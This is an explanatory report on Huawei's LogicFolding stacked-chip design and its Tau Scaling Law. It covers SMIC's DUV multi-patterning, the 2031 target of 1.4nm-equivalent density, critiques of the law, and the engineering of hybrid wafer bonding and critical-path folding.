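# Huawei's LogicFolding chip design and its target of 1.4nm-equivalent density by 2031

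## What did Huawei announce, and why can it not simply make smaller transistors?

LogicFolding is a chip design method from the Chinese technology company Huawei. It divides a chip's circuits between stacked layers of transistors, which shortens the wires between them. He Tingbo (He is the family name), the president of Huawei's semiconductor business, presented it on 25 May 2026 in a keynote at the IEEE International Symposium on Circuits and Systems in Shanghai. She had kept out of public view since 2019, according to Cao in *Can Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ help China beat the US tech blockade?* (2026).

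He Tingbo made three claims, which Huawei (2026) repeated in a statement the same day. First, she proposed that chip engineers, who have long aimed to shrink transistors, aim instead to cut the time signals take to travel. Huawei calls this principle the Tau (τ) Scaling Law. Second, she presented LogicFolding, a technique that applies the principle to circuits. The third claim, which made the headlines, was that Huawei expects its high-end chips to reach a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4nm process by 2031. No company has yet brought that generation of manufacturing into production. She also told reporters that Huawei could advance a long way without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). These machines print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them,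 and China cannot buy them.

Huawei said its Kirin phone processors due in autumn 2026 would be the first chips to use LogicFolding. It has since put that chip on sale as the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei called it Kirin 2026 in papers from before the launch.

The obvious comparison for the 2031 target is A14, the 1.4nm-class process from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker. TSMC (2025) announced A14 in April 2025 for production in 2028, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, kept to that date in July 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). TSMC (2026) announced a slightly smaller successor, A13, for 2029. If both companies keep to their plans, Huawei will reach 1.4nm-class density about three years after TSMC. The Bloomberg report in Fortune put the gap in May 2026 at about five years.

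Huawei promised a density equivalent to 1.4nm by 2031, not the "1.4-nanometer chips" described in the same report. Two stacked layers can fit as many transistors above each square millimetre as a single layer of smaller transistors can, so Huawei could reach that density without using smaller transistors. Investors liked the news. Fortune reported that shares in SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's Kirin chips, rose more than 18% that day, that its competitor Hua Hong rose by the daily limit of 20%, and that Shanghai's Star 50 index reached a record.

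### Transistors, wafers and node names

A transistor is an electrical switch that represents a one when it is on and a zero when it is off. A single chip can hold billions of them, according to the equipment maker KLA. Manufacturers build transistors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that usually measures 300mm across, and then saw the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies, each of which becomes a chip. The process takes thousands of steps, according to ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, and a wafer can yield from a few dozen to thousands of dies, depending on their size. Huawei's 2025 phone processor, the Kirin 9030, covers about 140 square millimetres, so a 300mm wafer has room for somewhat fewer than 500 of them, before any losses to defects.

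Transistor density is the number of transistors that fit into a given area, usually measured in millions per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). It matters because a phone has little room for a bigger chip, and bigger chips mean fewer per wafer. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin 9030 at the research firm SemiAnalysis and compared it with its predecessor, the Kirin 9020. The two dies have nearly the same area, but a denser process let Huawei fit an additional mid-sized processor core, two more graphics units and larger caches (the fast memory next to the cores) on the newer one.

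A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named with a length such as 7nm, 5nm or 1.4nm. For decades, that number matched the length of a physical part of the transistor. According to Intel, this stopped being true in 1997. Companies still give newer processes smaller numbers, but the numbers are now only labels. SMIC's two most recent processes, N+2 and N+3, both belong to the 7nm class. On N+3, neighbouring transistor gates are 57nm apart, centre to centre, and the closest wires are 32.5nm apart.

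*The Node Is Nonsense*, an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a proposal to replace the labels with those same two distances. The contacted gate pitch is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the smallest distance between neighbouring wires. Together they limit how small a logic circuit can be, but either one alone can be very misleading. SMIC's 32.5nm metal pitch is tighter than the 36nm pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use 18A, a process several generations more advanced. Yet Ahmad and Wagner put the density of SMIC's process 38% below that of Intel's densest 18A circuits, and they call their own headline comparison cherry-picked.

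By one count, N+3 reaches 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process in the same class. Huawei uses a different formula, which gives higher figures.

### How light prints a pattern

Chip makers draw these structures with light. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern of one layer, and lenses shrink the image and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then moves the wafer a little and prints the next copy. Chemical steps turn the exposed pattern into lines and trenches, and the cycle repeats for the next layer.

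How fine the pattern can be follows from a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ combines everything else about the process, and it cannot physically fall below 0.25.

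The older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses light with a wavelength of 193nm in its most advanced form. The best DUV optics have a numerical aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. With k₁ at its limit, the formula gives a feature size of about 36nm. In practice the machines print features of 38nm, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5nm, about a fourteenth as long. The newest EUV machines have a much lower numerical aperture, 0.55, because they have to use mirrors, but the shorter wavelength far outweighs that. The same calculation gives about 6nm.

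The light also makes these machines hard to copy. To produce it, ASML's source drops 50,000 tiny beads of molten tin through a chamber every second, each travelling at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each bead, and a second, stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light.

### How SMIC gets below the DUV limit

A 38nm feature is a single line. A row of wires also needs a gap of the same width beside each line, so the smallest pitch (one line plus one gap) that a single DUV exposure can print is about 76nm. SMIC's tightest wires have a pitch less than half of that. Because SMIC has no EUV machines, it makes them with multi-patterning, which builds one fine pattern in several steps.

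In the variant relevant here, the machine first prints parallel lines of a sacrificial material, called mandrels, at a pitch that DUV can easily manage. A thin film then covers them, and an etch removes it everywhere except on the mandrels' side walls. Another etch removes the mandrels, leaving two thin walls of film for each one, so there are twice as many lines at half the pitch. This is self-aligned double patterning, and it lowers the limit from 76nm to 38nm. Using these walls as mandrels for a second round halves the pitch again. This is self-aligned quadruple patterning, and the newsletter writer chentfred puts its limit at about 19nm in *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*.

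Ahmad and Wagner found signs of both variants when they cut through the Kirin 9030 and imaged the layers with an electron microscope. The lowest layer of wires, at 32.5nm, is too fine for double patterning, and its line widths fit quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38nm and 40nm, fit double patterning at the limit of its range. SMIC appears to have used quadruple patterning for the transistors as well. Their channels are thin upright fins of silicon about 32nm apart, and the arrangement of the fins fits a starting pattern with a pitch of 128nm that was halved twice.

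DUV can draw lines fine enough for the fins of 7nm and 5nm chips, which *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* puts at pitches of 18 to 28nm. The article describes a method that starts from DUV lines at a 90nm pitch, which two halvings would bring to 22.5nm. SMIC is stuck at the 7nm class because it is hard to do this on layer after layer, at a cost that customers will pay and with enough working chips at the end.

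Part of that cost comes from the masks. The spacer method makes only unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs short pieces of wire in particular places, so further exposures must cut the lines. Chentfred's *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* analyses a SMIC patent application in which one mask defines the five signal wires that run through a standard block of logic, and cutting them can take up to four more masks. The application does not prove that SMIC works this way in its factories, though Ahmad and Wagner also counted five such wires on N+3.

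Errors build up too. If the film is slightly too thick, or a mandrel slightly too wide, the gaps between the final lines come out uneven. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* calls this pitch walking and warns that it can reduce performance and power efficiency. The narrow wires in the lowest layer of the Kirin 9030 alternate between widths of about 21.5nm and 24nm, and a narrower wire has a higher resistance. The cutting masks also have to land on lines a few tens of nanometres apart. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, the analysis firm TechInsights, which also took the chip apart, concluded that the patterning steps for the wiring must align extremely precisely or the yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) collapses.

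One EUV exposure can often replace several exposures made without it. Intel says it uses EUV heavily in its Intel 4 process because this simplifies manufacturing and improves yield. TSMC's N6 is a good comparison for SMIC's N+3 because it uses EUV and is only slightly less dense. Its tightest wires have a relaxed pitch of about 40nm, and Ahmad and Wagner saw no need for quadruple patterning in any of its metal layers. SMIC needed a more laborious process to reach N+3's density.

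### From TSMC to SMIC

Huawei once had access to the best chip factories. It formally established its chip design unit, HiSilicon, in 2004, and He Tingbo helped build it up, according to Aaj TV's *Huawei's 'chip queen' etches her name in China's tech folklore* (2026). HiSilicon only designs chips, so TSMC manufactured them. Ahmad and Wagner describe Huawei as one of TSMC's largest customers in those years. They say it was the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV, and was, with Apple, among the first customers for N5, TSMC's 5nm process.

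US sanctions began in 2019 and cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei then bought the processors for its flagship phones from Qualcomm, but export rules limited it to versions without 5G.

In 2023 Huawei came back with a chip of its own, the Kirin 9000s, which supported 5G and appeared in the Mate 60 Pro phone. According to The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows*, a TechInsights teardown confirmed that SMIC had made the chip on a 7nm-class process without EUV equipment. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports the view that this process, called N+2, closely copied TSMC's N7. The chip was a political triumph, but its manufacturing process was a step back from TSMC's N5, which had been used for the Kirin 9000 it replaced.

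The next two Kirin generations, the 9010 and the 9020, stayed on N+2. The Kirin 9030 moved to N+3 in 2025. A standard block of logic takes up about 18% less area on N+3 than on N+2, based on measurements that Ahmad and Wagner published. In its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, TechInsights also found a real gain in density, but judged N+3 to be significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's best phone chip in 2025 was therefore made on a less advanced process than the one Huawei had used in 2020, before it lost TSMC as a supplier.

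The chips' clock speeds barely rose in the meantime. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), the paper accompanying the keynote, lists the top clock frequency of each year's fastest core as 2.6GHz in 2023, 2.65GHz in 2024 and 2.75GHz in 2025, a gain of less than 6% in two years. At the conference, He Tingbo said that Huawei's phone processors had entered a "performance saturation zone" after the Kirin 9030 Pro, as translated in Gizmochina's *Huawei previews Kirin 2026 chip with higher transistor density and efficiency* (2026). She dated the start of the problem earlier, saying that "geometric scaling plateaued for us six years ago," according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026).

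Both descriptions oversimplify slightly. SMIC did shrink its circuits between 2023 and 2025, though slowly, and saturation describes the processor cores better than the rest of the chip. In one standard graphics test that Ahmad and Wagner cite, the Kirin 9030 Pro was 70% faster than the 9020, mostly because Huawei had raised the number of graphics units from four to six. The processor cores are the weak point. The Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while the small core that Apple uses for light work is 20% faster at whole-number arithmetic and draws 1 watt. SMIC's manufacturing is not the only cause, since Huawei's core designs are also a few generations behind.

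SMIC could shrink its circuits again. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what a hypothetical successor, N+4, would need. Its logic blocks would have to be about 13% shorter, and its gates would have to be 54nm apart instead of 57nm. The wires above the gates would also have to be closer together. Two wiring layers now need only double patterning. In one of them, the wires would go from 40nm apart to about 35nm, which requires quadruple patterning. The other would probably require it too, unless SMIC gave up some freedom in how it routes the wires. Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible by itself but expect the whole to be harder, slower and more expensive than the move from N+2 to N+3. They estimate that N+4 would reach 137.8 MTr/mm², about the density of TSMC's N5, which Huawei was already using in 2020.

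## What is the Tau Scaling Law?

The goal of the Tau Scaling Law is shorter delays instead of smaller transistors. He Tingbo argues for it in the paper that accompanied her keynote. She posted the paper on the Chinese preprint server ChinaXiv the same day and revised it in July 2026. Her argument starts from two older rules, Moore's Law and Dennard scaling.

### Why shrinking worked, and why it slowed

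In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, an interval he later revised to two years. The industry turned this observation, known as Moore's Law, into a schedule. The law did not explain why smaller transistors made better chips.

Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM supplied much of the explanation in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, the electric field inside it stays constant, and the gains in density, power and speed can be calculated from that factor. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) works through one generation, in which dimensions and voltage both fall by 30%. Each transistor then takes up half the area and uses half the power, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many without drawing more power. Delays also fall by 30%, so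 the clock can run about 40% faster.

A transistor switches by moving a charge equal to voltage (V) times capacitance (C), and the current (I) determines how quickly the charge moves, so the delay is VC/I. When all three shrink by a factor of K, so does the delay, and *DeepScaleTool* (2021) lists this same factor, 1/K. Engineers could therefore calculate how much shrinking transistors would shorten the delay long before Huawei proposed making shorter delays the goal.

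Dennard scaling broke down around 2005, when voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size. Packing more transistors into the same area now produced more heat. According to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), clock speeds began to level off in 2006 for this reason, and manufacturers turned to chips with several processor cores.

Moore's Law lasted longer, but He Tingbo argues that shrinking transistors has brought smaller and smaller gains since the 7nm generation. Electrons in very short transistors reach a top speed, so halving the length of the channel now only halves the switching delay instead of cutting it to a quarter. The thin wires around the transistors now add more delay than the transistors themselves. Designing a chip for a 2nm process can also cost more than $1 billion, and the cost per transistor has begun to rise in the most advanced processes. She told the *People's Daily*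 that the whole industry would reach a physical limit within a decade and that outside restrictions had brought Huawei to it early, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Pan.

Her central claim, based on this history, is that smaller transistors mattered because they saved time. They switched faster, denser wiring shortened the distances signals travelled, and chips that held more functions needed fewer slow transfers to other chips. In a follow-up article from September, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), she calls shrinking "a means, not an end". On this view, a company that cannot shrink its transistors can look for other ways to save time.

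This is hard to dispute as an account of speed, but smaller transistors were also cheaper and, under Dennard's rules, used less power. A measure of time leaves out both benefits. Judged by time alone, a chip that is 10% faster and costs twice as much counts as progress. He Tingbo acknowledges that the measure leaves out energy, and says designers must pursue energy savings as a separate discipline.

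### One symbol at four levels

In electronics, τ usually stands for the time constant of a simple circuit, which is its resistance (R) multiplied by its capacitance (C). After one τ, the output voltage has moved about 63% of the way to its final value. Doubling a wire's length doubles both its resistance and its capacitance, so the delay roughly quadruples unless designers insert amplifiers along the wire.

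He Tingbo uses the term much more broadly than this. She assigns a τ to each of four levels, ranging from a trillionth of a second for a transistor to seconds for a job in a data centre. At the upper levels, τ includes delays that have little to do with resistance and capacitance, such as waiting for a reply from another machine. The examples below come from her paper, from Huawei's statement and from Silicon Semiconductor's account of the keynote.

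| Level | What τ measures | One way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor | The time a transistor and the wires next to it take to switch | Strained silicon, a crystal stretched or squeezed so that charge moves through it more easily |
| Circuit | The time a signal takes to travel along its path | Shorter wires, which is the purpose of LogicFolding |
| Chip | The time to compute a result or fetch data from memory | Designing software and hardware together so that more work runs in parallel |
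| System | The time chips and machines take to exchange messages and synchronise | UnifiedBus, a single Huawei communication protocol that replaces several |

Some of these methods are old. Chip makers have used strained silicon since the early 2000s, and Huawei said its earlier products already used it.

Two formulas tie the levels together. The first is

τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)

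which states that the overall delay depends on the delays at the four levels. The second describes progress from one generation to the next:

τ(n+1) = τ(n) / α

Here n is the generation number, and α is the factor by which the delay shrinks. He Tingbo gives a yearly α of about 1.3 for phones and other devices with tight power limits, about 1.5 for self-driving systems in vehicles, and up to 10 for AI workloads. Over five years, an α of 1.3 would cut a delay to 27% of its original value, an α of 1.5 would cut it to 13%, and an α of 10 would cut it to 1/100,000.

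### Is it a law?

In the paper, He Tingbo never specifies the function f in the first formula, writing only that each level's τ builds on the levels beneath it, plus the overheads of organisation and communication.

That function determines how much any improvement speeds up the whole system. Suppose a task has 20 milliseconds of computing and 80 milliseconds of moving data. If the two happen one after the other, the task takes 100 milliseconds, and chips that compute twice as fast cut it to 90. If they happen at the same time, the task takes 80 milliseconds, and the faster chips save no time. Both cases occur in practice. Huawei's AI training systems overlap communication with computing, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Without f, nobody can calculate a system's τ from its parts or predict how much a gain at one level will reduce it.

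The second formula is complete, but He Tingbo takes her values for α from what she calls production experience in each market, not from a theory. She does not give the measurements behind them or say which delay the 1.3 for phones refers to. Dennard derived his factor from transistor physics, and it applied to any transistor that engineers shrank by his rules.

Whether the rule holds can depend on which measure is used. From the Kirin 9020 to the Kirin 9030 Pro, the top clock speed rose by only about 4%, far short of a 1.3-fold gain in 2025, while the graphics score rose by 70%, which is more than that.

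Huawei's plans for its phone chips raise the same question. Clock speeds should rise from 3.1GHz in 2026 to 4GHz in 2029, or about 9% a year. An α of 1.3 over those three years would cut the delay by a factor of 2.2. The faster clock would contribute a factor of only 1.3, so most of the improvement, a factor of 1.7, would have to come from better core designs, more parallel work, faster memory and software. Ahmad and Wagner report one such gain: the Kirin 9030's mid-sized cores do 17% more whole-number work per clock cycle than the 9020's.

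The value for AI is the least informative of the three, because "up to 10" could mean any smaller number. He Tingbo justifies it by saying that throughput in AI translates directly into economic value. That is a reason to want fast progress, but it isn't evidence that progress will be fast. A physical delay also can't keep falling tenfold every year for long, since no signal travels faster than light, so the figure probably includes the effect of adding more chips.

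If so, it mixes two quantities. Throughput is the amount of work a system finishes per second, and delay is how long one piece of work takes. A second chip can double the throughput without making any single task finish sooner. He Tingbo writes that τ governs both, but the first LogicFolding chip illustrates how one can change without the other. In Huawei's tests, the AI block of the Kirin 9050 Pro matched its predecessor's throughput at a clock speed 63% lower, because it had more large cores working side by side. Each clock cycle took longer, but the block used far less power.

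Moore's Law is not a law of nature either, so that alone is no reason to reject the word "law" for τ scaling. But Moore's Law gave a single rate for something anyone could count, and outsiders checked it against new chips for decades. A similar test of the Tau Scaling Law would need a named workload, a published delay for each year and a value of α fixed in advance. He Tingbo goes some way towards this by calling for new benchmarks, "τ-profiles", that would record the main delay at each level of a system. The industry does not have them yet, and each profile would list several numbers, while the law is meant to provide a single measure. The July revision of her paper added production data on the first LogicFolding chip and a more detailed roadmap, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. These additions are more useful for judging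 the chip than for judging the law.

### The 381 chips

As its main evidence that the law works in practice, Huawei says it designed and mass-produced 381 chips based on the law in six years. He Tingbo's paper gives the period as May 2020 to May 2026 and mentions phones, AI, cars, industrial equipment and infrastructure. That is more than one new chip a week, mostly without access to TSMC, which is good evidence of a large and productive design organisation.

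The 381 chips are much weaker evidence for the law. None of them can have used LogicFolding in a product on sale, because the Kirin 9050 Pro, the first to do so, came later. Neither Huawei's statement nor the paper lists the chips or gives their delays before and after a redesign.

He Tingbo writes that the τ thesis "has held up" across these chips, but her supporting results come from elsewhere or from only a few products. She first cites transistor density, which she describes as rising from 155 million per square millimetre towards more than 400 million by 2031. Most of that rise is a forecast, and τ is supposed to replace density as a measure. She also cites the first LogicFolding phone chip, which her own table did not yet list as mass-produced, and two data-centre technologies for moving data between chips.

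There is also nothing to compare the 381 chips with. Every chip company already works hard to reduce resistance and capacitance, as Robinson (2026) points out in *Huawei's chip law looks less like Moore and more like marketing*, so a chip designed under the law could look exactly the same as one designed by ordinary good practice. Silicon Semiconductor describes the 381 as products of a "broader design philosophy", which is probably more accurate than treating them as 381 tests of a law.

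In October 2026, Huawei extended the law to the design of mobile base stations, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei deploys Tau Law in base-station design* (2026). Applying the law to more products makes it harder to think of a result that would count against it.

### A new name for an old practice?

Ahmad and Wagner write that engineers outside Huawei call this approach system-technology co-optimization. The term means choosing the manufacturing process, packaging, chip architecture and software together, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. He Tingbo lists the term among the keywords of her September article, which presents τ scaling as part of the approach's theoretical foundation. On her account, Huawei is supplying a theory for an existing practice.

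Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, doubts that there is much theory behind the Tau Scaling Law. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026), he finds "little new here" and jokes that Huawei has just learned electrical engineering and now wants to teach it to the world. Hutcheson takes He Tingbo's point to be only that speed depends on more than shrinking transistors, and he calls LogicFolding a rebranding of advanced packaging.

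The independent chip analyst Ian Cutress is milder. He does not think τ scaling is a bad idea, but he would advise Huawei to be humbler about it. "You're not redefining the view. You're refocusing the view," he said, as quoted in Zafar's *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore's Law*. Cutress agrees that Moore's Law has long served as a proxy for something else. He sees the real news as how finely Huawei says it can join two layers of logic, a claim that does not depend on the τ scaling law.

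Some of the support is also cautious. China's Science and Technology Daily's *Tau Scaling Law* (2026) predicts that the law will reshape the industry's basic principles, but calls it a newly proposed methodology and leaves open how well it will apply in different settings. According to DIGITIMES's *Huawei founder endorses Tau Law as sole path for post-Moore chip development* (2026), Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has called the law the company's only path forward in chips and said that Huawei is not trying to disrupt the existing industry. Huawei can follow that path without proving that the law holds for other companies.

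The best argument for the law is that it can help engineers in different specialties work together. In *Does Huawei's Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel*, Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, calls it the most coherent framework yet for progress after Moore's Law because it gives specialists a "shared optimization currency". Design software has traditionally treated area, timing and power as separate goals. An engineer who improves a transistor and one who redesigns a network may each meet their own target and still do little for the finished product. If both must state their gains in units of time, a manager can see which delay is largest and spend money on reducing it, as He Tingbo recommends.

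According to Baptista and Pan, Handel Jones, head of the consultancy International Business Strategies, said on a panel about the Tau Scaling Law that optimising a whole system for time would dramatically change what chip design software must do.

He Tingbo gives one small example of τ as a tool for decisions. Stacking circuits brings designers more usable silicon area and shorter wires, but every vertical connection between the layers adds resistance and capacitance of its own. She therefore sets a condition for each additional layer:

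τ_benefit > τ_penalty

The benefit is the area gained and the wire length saved, and the penalty is the delay from the vertical connections. Time is still an incomplete common unit for comparing them, because she gives no rate for converting silicon area into time. For a single signal path, though, engineers can calculate both the benefit and the penalty in picoseconds, which can show that folding is a mistake. She says that folding is already worthwhile for the slowest paths in phone chips and for memory, and that it will become worthwhile in more places as the connections become finer.

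## How does LogicFolding divide a circuit between stacked layers?

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. At each tick, small storage circuits called registers take in new values and hold them until the next tick. The logic between one group of registers and the next consists of gates, which are circuits of a few transistors that combine ones and zeros. A signal leaves a register, passes through a chain of gates and must reach the next register before the clock ticks again.

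The slowest chain, called the critical path, limits the clock frequency, because a faster clock would make registers store values before they are ready. At 2.75GHz, the top speed of the Kirin 9030 Pro, a signal has 364 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to get from one register to the next. At the 3.1GHz that Huawei gives for the Kirin 9050 Pro, it has 323. To reach the higher speed, engineers have to cut about 41 picoseconds from every path that used all 364.

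### Why long wires are slow

They can look for those picoseconds in the gates or in the wires between them. He Tingbo concentrates on the wires, because doubling a wire's length roughly quadruples its delay. For a plain wire, the delay is approximately

t = 0.38 × r × c × L²

Here r and c are the wire's resistance and capacitance per micrometre, and L is its length. The factor 0.38 appears because the resistance and capacitance are spread along the wire.

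Halving a wire's length cuts its signal delay to a quarter, because its resistance and capacitance both halve. For example, a 400µm wire with 5 ohms and 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre (round numbers for illustration, not Huawei's) has a resistance of 2,000 ohms and a capacitance of 80 femtofarads, so a signal takes about 61 picoseconds to cross it. At 200µm, the delay falls to about 15 picoseconds.

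In practice, designers usually divide a long wire with amplifiers called repeaters. If a repeater in the middle of the 400µm wire adds 10 picoseconds, the signal takes 15 + 10 + 15 = 40 picoseconds to cross instead of 61. On a longer wire with a repeater every 200µm, each additional 200µm adds 25 picoseconds. The delay therefore grows in proportion to the length, so halving the wire cuts the delay by only about half.

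Repeaters therefore make the gain from folding smaller than the square law suggests. But a shorter wire needs fewer repeaters, which saves the silicon they take up and the power they use whenever the signal changes.

### Splitting one path

*韬定律，终于亮剑了* (朱, 2026) reports that Sung Kyu Lim, a University of Southern California professor who has long studied stacked logic, compares the technique to folding paper. When a sheet twice as long as it is wide is folded in half, the midpoints of its short edges, which were two widths apart, meet. Points close together on the same half stay the same distance apart. Folding can therefore shorten a few wires enormously while changing the average length much less.

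Designers decide which layer each gate belongs on. For example, a path might have six gates, with the first three on the left of a block and the last three 300µm to the right because other circuits fill the space between them. A designer can move the last three to the other layer, directly above the first three. The signal then goes from the third gate up through the wiring of its own die, crosses into the other die, and goes down through that die's wiring to the fourth gate. The two layers of transistors are only micrometres apart.

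*韬定律，细节再公开* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), describes the same exchange. On a flat chip, signals may cross hundreds of micrometres of wire or more, and folding replaces some of these routes with vertical ones at least ten times shorter.

He Tingbo writes that, for the circuit designer, the two layers behave like a single continuous fabric, as if the boundary between the wafers were one more layer of wiring. Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone-chip products, also contrasts the design with ordinary stacking, in which companies finish separate chips and then join them. Xu said Huawei plans the circuit in three dimensions from the start and designs its dies together as one chip, according to 快科技's *麒麟2027已就绪 测试结果符合预期！华为：韬定律不是简单把几颗芯片叠在一起* (2026).

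In theory, manufacturers could divide a circuit more finely by building a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first, on the same wafer. This method, called sequential 3D integration, would let them place each transistor or gate individually. According to the July revision of He's paper, given in Chinese by ZeR0 (2026) in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*, Huawei did not choose it because the heat needed to make the upper transistors can damage the ones below. Huawei instead builds two complete wafers separately and then bonds them.

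### Joining two wafers

Hybrid bonding joins the layers. Manufacturers finish the transistors and wiring on both wafers, then cover each with an insulator, usually a form of glass, with copper pads set into it. They polish both surfaces almost perfectly flat, leaving the copper a few nanometres lower than the insulator. After cleaning, they turn one wafer over and press the two together, face to face. The insulators stick to each other at room temperature. Heating the stack then makes the copper expand more than the insulator around it, so the facing pads meet and fuse. "Hybrid" refers to the two kinds of joint, insulator to insulator and metal to metal.

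The hybrid bonds in the Kirin 9050 Pro have a pitch of 1.5µm, according to Huawei. Solder bumps, an older way to connect dies, are usually tens of micrometres apart, so hundreds of hybrid bonds fit into the space of one bump.

With pads this small, the wafers must be aligned to within 0.5µm across their full 300mm width, according to He Tingbo. If the pads are half as wide as their pitch, or 0.75µm, an error of 0.5µm leaves only a third of each pad's width touching its partner, and the edge of the neighbouring pad is 0.25µm away. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, so if one wafer is one degree warmer than the other, its edge shifts by about 0.4µm relative to the centre, which is most of the limit. Wafers also warp. According to 李's *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文*, He's September article lists this among the remaining problems, along with alignment, polishing, cleaning and mechanical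 stress between the layers.

Face-to-face bonding puts the wiring of both wafers in the middle of the stack, with silicon on the outside. Power and outside signals then have to pass through the silicon of one die, using vertical metal conductors called through-silicon vias (TSVs). Manufacturers thin that die's wafer from the back so that the vias can be short and narrow.

A TSV takes space away from transistors because it goes through the layer that contains them, whereas a bond sits above the wiring. Copper also contracts several times as much as silicon when the chip cools after manufacture, so a copper via strains the crystal around it. This strain makes some nearby transistors faster or slower than the designer calculated, so designers leave an empty ring, called the keep-out zone, around each via.

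He Tingbo gives an upper limit of 1.5µm for both the width of a via and its keep-out zone, the empty ring around it, and a via pitch below 6µm. If the ring extends 1.5µm on every side, one via takes up a circle 4.5µm across. That circle has room for about 1,700 transistors at the density Huawei gives for the Kirin 9030 Pro, assuming transistors fill 68% of the area, as they do in Huawei's designs.

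A via also blocks wiring above the transistors, up to the layer on which it lands. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, the vias land one layer below the top, so they block wires in nearly all the layers. He Tingbo expects the vias in later chips to land much lower, which would free over 30% of the upper routing space.

### The gear ratio

The closer together the bonds are, the more finely designers can split a circuit. Huawei measures this with the gear ratio, which is the bonding pitch divided by the pitch of the wires in the chip's top metal layer. On the Kirin 9050 Pro, the bonding pitch is 1.5μm and the wire pitch is 0.72μm, so the ratio is about 2.1.

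At that ratio, there is only about one bond for every two neighbouring wires. A wire without a bond directly above it has to run sideways to a free one, which adds length that folding was supposed to remove. He Tingbo calls the result bird-cage routing. At a ratio of 1, every top wire could have its own bond and the detours would almost disappear. She says the ratio has to be below about 3 in practice. With 720nm wires, a ratio of 3 corresponds to a pitch of 2.16µm, so Huawei set itself a limit of 2µm.

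The ratio also affects how finely designers can divide a circuit, according to the Economic Observer's (经济观察报) *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026). When bonds are sparse, designers can only assign whole functional blocks to one layer or the other. When the ratio is below 3, they can divide much smaller units of a circuit. Near 1, the two wafers resemble two metal layers of the same chip. In the July revision, He Tingbo describes this as a change from discrete to continuous optimisation, since software can try many small changes instead of a few large ones.

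The word "continuous" is somewhat too strong for a gear ratio of 2.1, which compares the bonds with the top wires, the coarsest on the chip. SMIC's finest wires are 32.5nm apart, so about 46 of them would fit between the centres of two neighbouring bonds. Each bond serves a square 1.5µm on a side, which has room for about 240 transistors in one layer, or 60 simple gates of four transistors each. Designers can choose a layer for each gate, but there are too few bonds to give every gate its own connection to the other layer.

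### Which paths are worth folding

Under He Tingbo's test, the benefit of folding must exceed the penalty. The wire from the earlier example shows how the test works for a single path.

Suppose one crossing, including the trip through both dies' wiring and any detour to a free bond, adds 5 picoseconds (another illustrative figure). Halving the plain 400µm wire saves 46 picoseconds, so folding is clearly worthwhile. Halving the wire with the repeater still saves 25. Halving a 100µm wire saves less than 3 picoseconds, so folding makes that path slower. The break-even length for a plain wire is about 130µm. If the signal has to return to its original layer, it crosses twice, and the break-even length rises to almost 190µm.

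Most wires on a chip are short, because layout software places connected gates close together. Shortening them further gains little, and even a large gain doesn't help a path that already has time to spare. This is one good reason Huawei folded only selected critical paths in the Kirin 9050 Pro, an approach He Tingbo calls deliberately conservative.

The gains from folding are also limited. Once a designer has shortened the slowest path, another path becomes the slowest. Its delay may come mainly from a long chain of gates, and folding can do little to reduce that kind of delay.

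Differences between the wafers are a further obstacle. Two wafers can come from different production lots, or even different manufacturing processes, and He Tingbo writes that their transistors and wires vary considerably more than those on one wafer. Designers must leave a larger safety margin on paths that cross between them, which uses up some of the time saved. A signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a register's old value before the register has stored it. A slower clock doesn't fix this, so designers have to build in the margin from the start.

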